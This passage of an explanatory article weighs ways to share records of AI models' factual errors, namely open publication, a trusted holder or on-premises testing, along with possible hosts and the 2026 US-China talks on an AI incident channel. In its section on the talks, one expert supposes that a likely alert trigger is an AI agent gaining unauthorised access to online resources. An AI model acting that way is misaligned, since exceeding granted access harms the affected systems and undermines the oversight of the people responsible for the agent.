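| | Open publication | Trusted holder | Tests on the owner's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories see | Every record | The records that the rules let them see, perhaps without the model's name | Scores for their own models |
| The public sees | Every record | Summaries, and older records if the holder releases them | Nothing, unless the parties publish the scores |
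| The host sees | Every record | Every record | Scores, if there is a host at all |
| A claimant gains | Labelled evidence for nothing | Something to ask a court for | Very little |
| Best suited to | Repairing models and warning users | Repairing and comparing models | Comparing models on sensitive documents |

Open publication cannot exclude free riders. It would help to give members new records at once and everyone else access after six months. The delay would have to be short enough that outsiders could still catch wrong reference answers before anyone had trained too much on them.

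The trusted holder is the most useful arrangement, but it requires the most trust because it would keep every company's errors in one place, where thieves could steal them or a court could demand them. The holder could reduce the damage by deleting the contributor's identity once a record had passed its checks, as NASA does with pilots' reports. But if it also ranks models, it needs to know who contributed each record so that it can test each model on other laboratories' records. In that case, it could label records with a code for each contributor and let an outside party hold the key that links codes to names.

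Data owners reveal the least when they test models on their own premises. An American hospital network could run an open Chinese model on 300 difficult patient files without the files leaving its own computers, then report that the model misread 12 of them. That count alone would give the model's developer little help in fixing the errors, but the hospital could add some detail without naming anyone, for example that nine of the 12 errors involved a changed dose.

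The arrangement works unevenly between the two countries, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are not. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese hospital could not run the equivalent test unless an American company put a copy of its model inside a secure environment that neither side could look into.

An owner could also lie about the scores, since nobody else can see the questions. A developer could catch crude lies by giving the owner 50 extra questions on which it already knows how its model behaves. If the owner reported wrong results for those questions, the developer would have good reason to doubt the rest. A careful liar would test the model on those 50 and report the results accurately, so for anything important the two sides would need an inspector they both accept.

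### Who could run it

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes behind the joint testing exercises, has the most relevant experience, because its members have already argued over prompts, translations and grading. It would be the natural host for a pool among allies. But China has never joined, so to host a wider pool the network would have to admit China or work with an outside partner, such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' institutes.

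The OECD already has an incident monitor and a reporting format, and its statisticians are used to making countries' figures comparable. China is not a member there either, but it might accept an OECD format more readily than an OECD database, since anyone can copy a format.

A UN body would solve the membership problem but create others. Yeni Şafak reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A database is not a regulation, but it would need American money or at least American records. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to summarise research, is not set up to store confidential errors.

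Medicine offers a more encouraging example of a UN link. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a foundation in Sweden, runs the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Regulators in more than 150 countries, including China, send it reports. The staff who handle the data work for the foundation, which gives them some protection from diplomatic disputes. Such disputes can still affect them, as when the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Drug companies, however, report side effects largely because the law requires it, and no government requires anything similar for hallucinations.

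A new consortium for evaluating AI risks could write its own rules on membership, access and secrecy. Laboratories would probably share more information with a consortium they funded, but its rankings would be less credible to everyone else. American companies have some experience of sharing, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A consortium with Chinese members would have almost no such experience to build on, and would probably do best to leave rankings to another organization at first.

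For the United States and China, two national collections in a common format look more realistic than one collection with a single host. Each country would hold its own sensitive records, publish the harmless ones and run tests for the other. The arrangement would have no neutral referee, which is a loss, but neither government would have to give its records to a body it distrusts.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

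The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but have not said publicly what information they will share. At an earlier meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A format for recording errors might be easier to discuss because it doesn't limit anyone's capabilities.

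Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026. In September, US and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent set up the AI dialogue during those talks and held its first session, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. China's State Council used nearly the same words a day later, but wrote "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise describes a dialogue on risks and benefits, another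 round in November and a channel for incidents.

Neither statement defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from late September, notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would pass on or when the channel would open. According to The Straits Times, Bessent spoke on 10 November of a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

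The experts who spoke to VOA expect a high threshold for alerts. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A hallucination might cause such an incident, but the alert would be about the shutdown and would have to go out long before anyone had written a reference answer.

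The dialogue is a more promising place than the channel to raise shared error records. Experts told VOA that the November round could count as a success if the two sides exchanged some information about recent incidents, their safety practices and how they assess risks. Each delegation could bring 20 harmless faithfulness errors to such a meeting and see whether the other side's engineers could reproduce them. Nobody seems to have suggested this publicly. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. An exchange of records would need the same protection.

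In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but Global Times did not report any agreement on error data. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described, so outsiders cannot check its wording or whether it covers the reporting of failures.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No public account of its results seems to have appeared. Wider relations had already become more difficult by then. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of a fragile détente. Martin adds that Washington announced new 20% tariffs on Chinese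 goods soon afterwards, and that China planned to restrict exports of humanoid robots. Trump was still due to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
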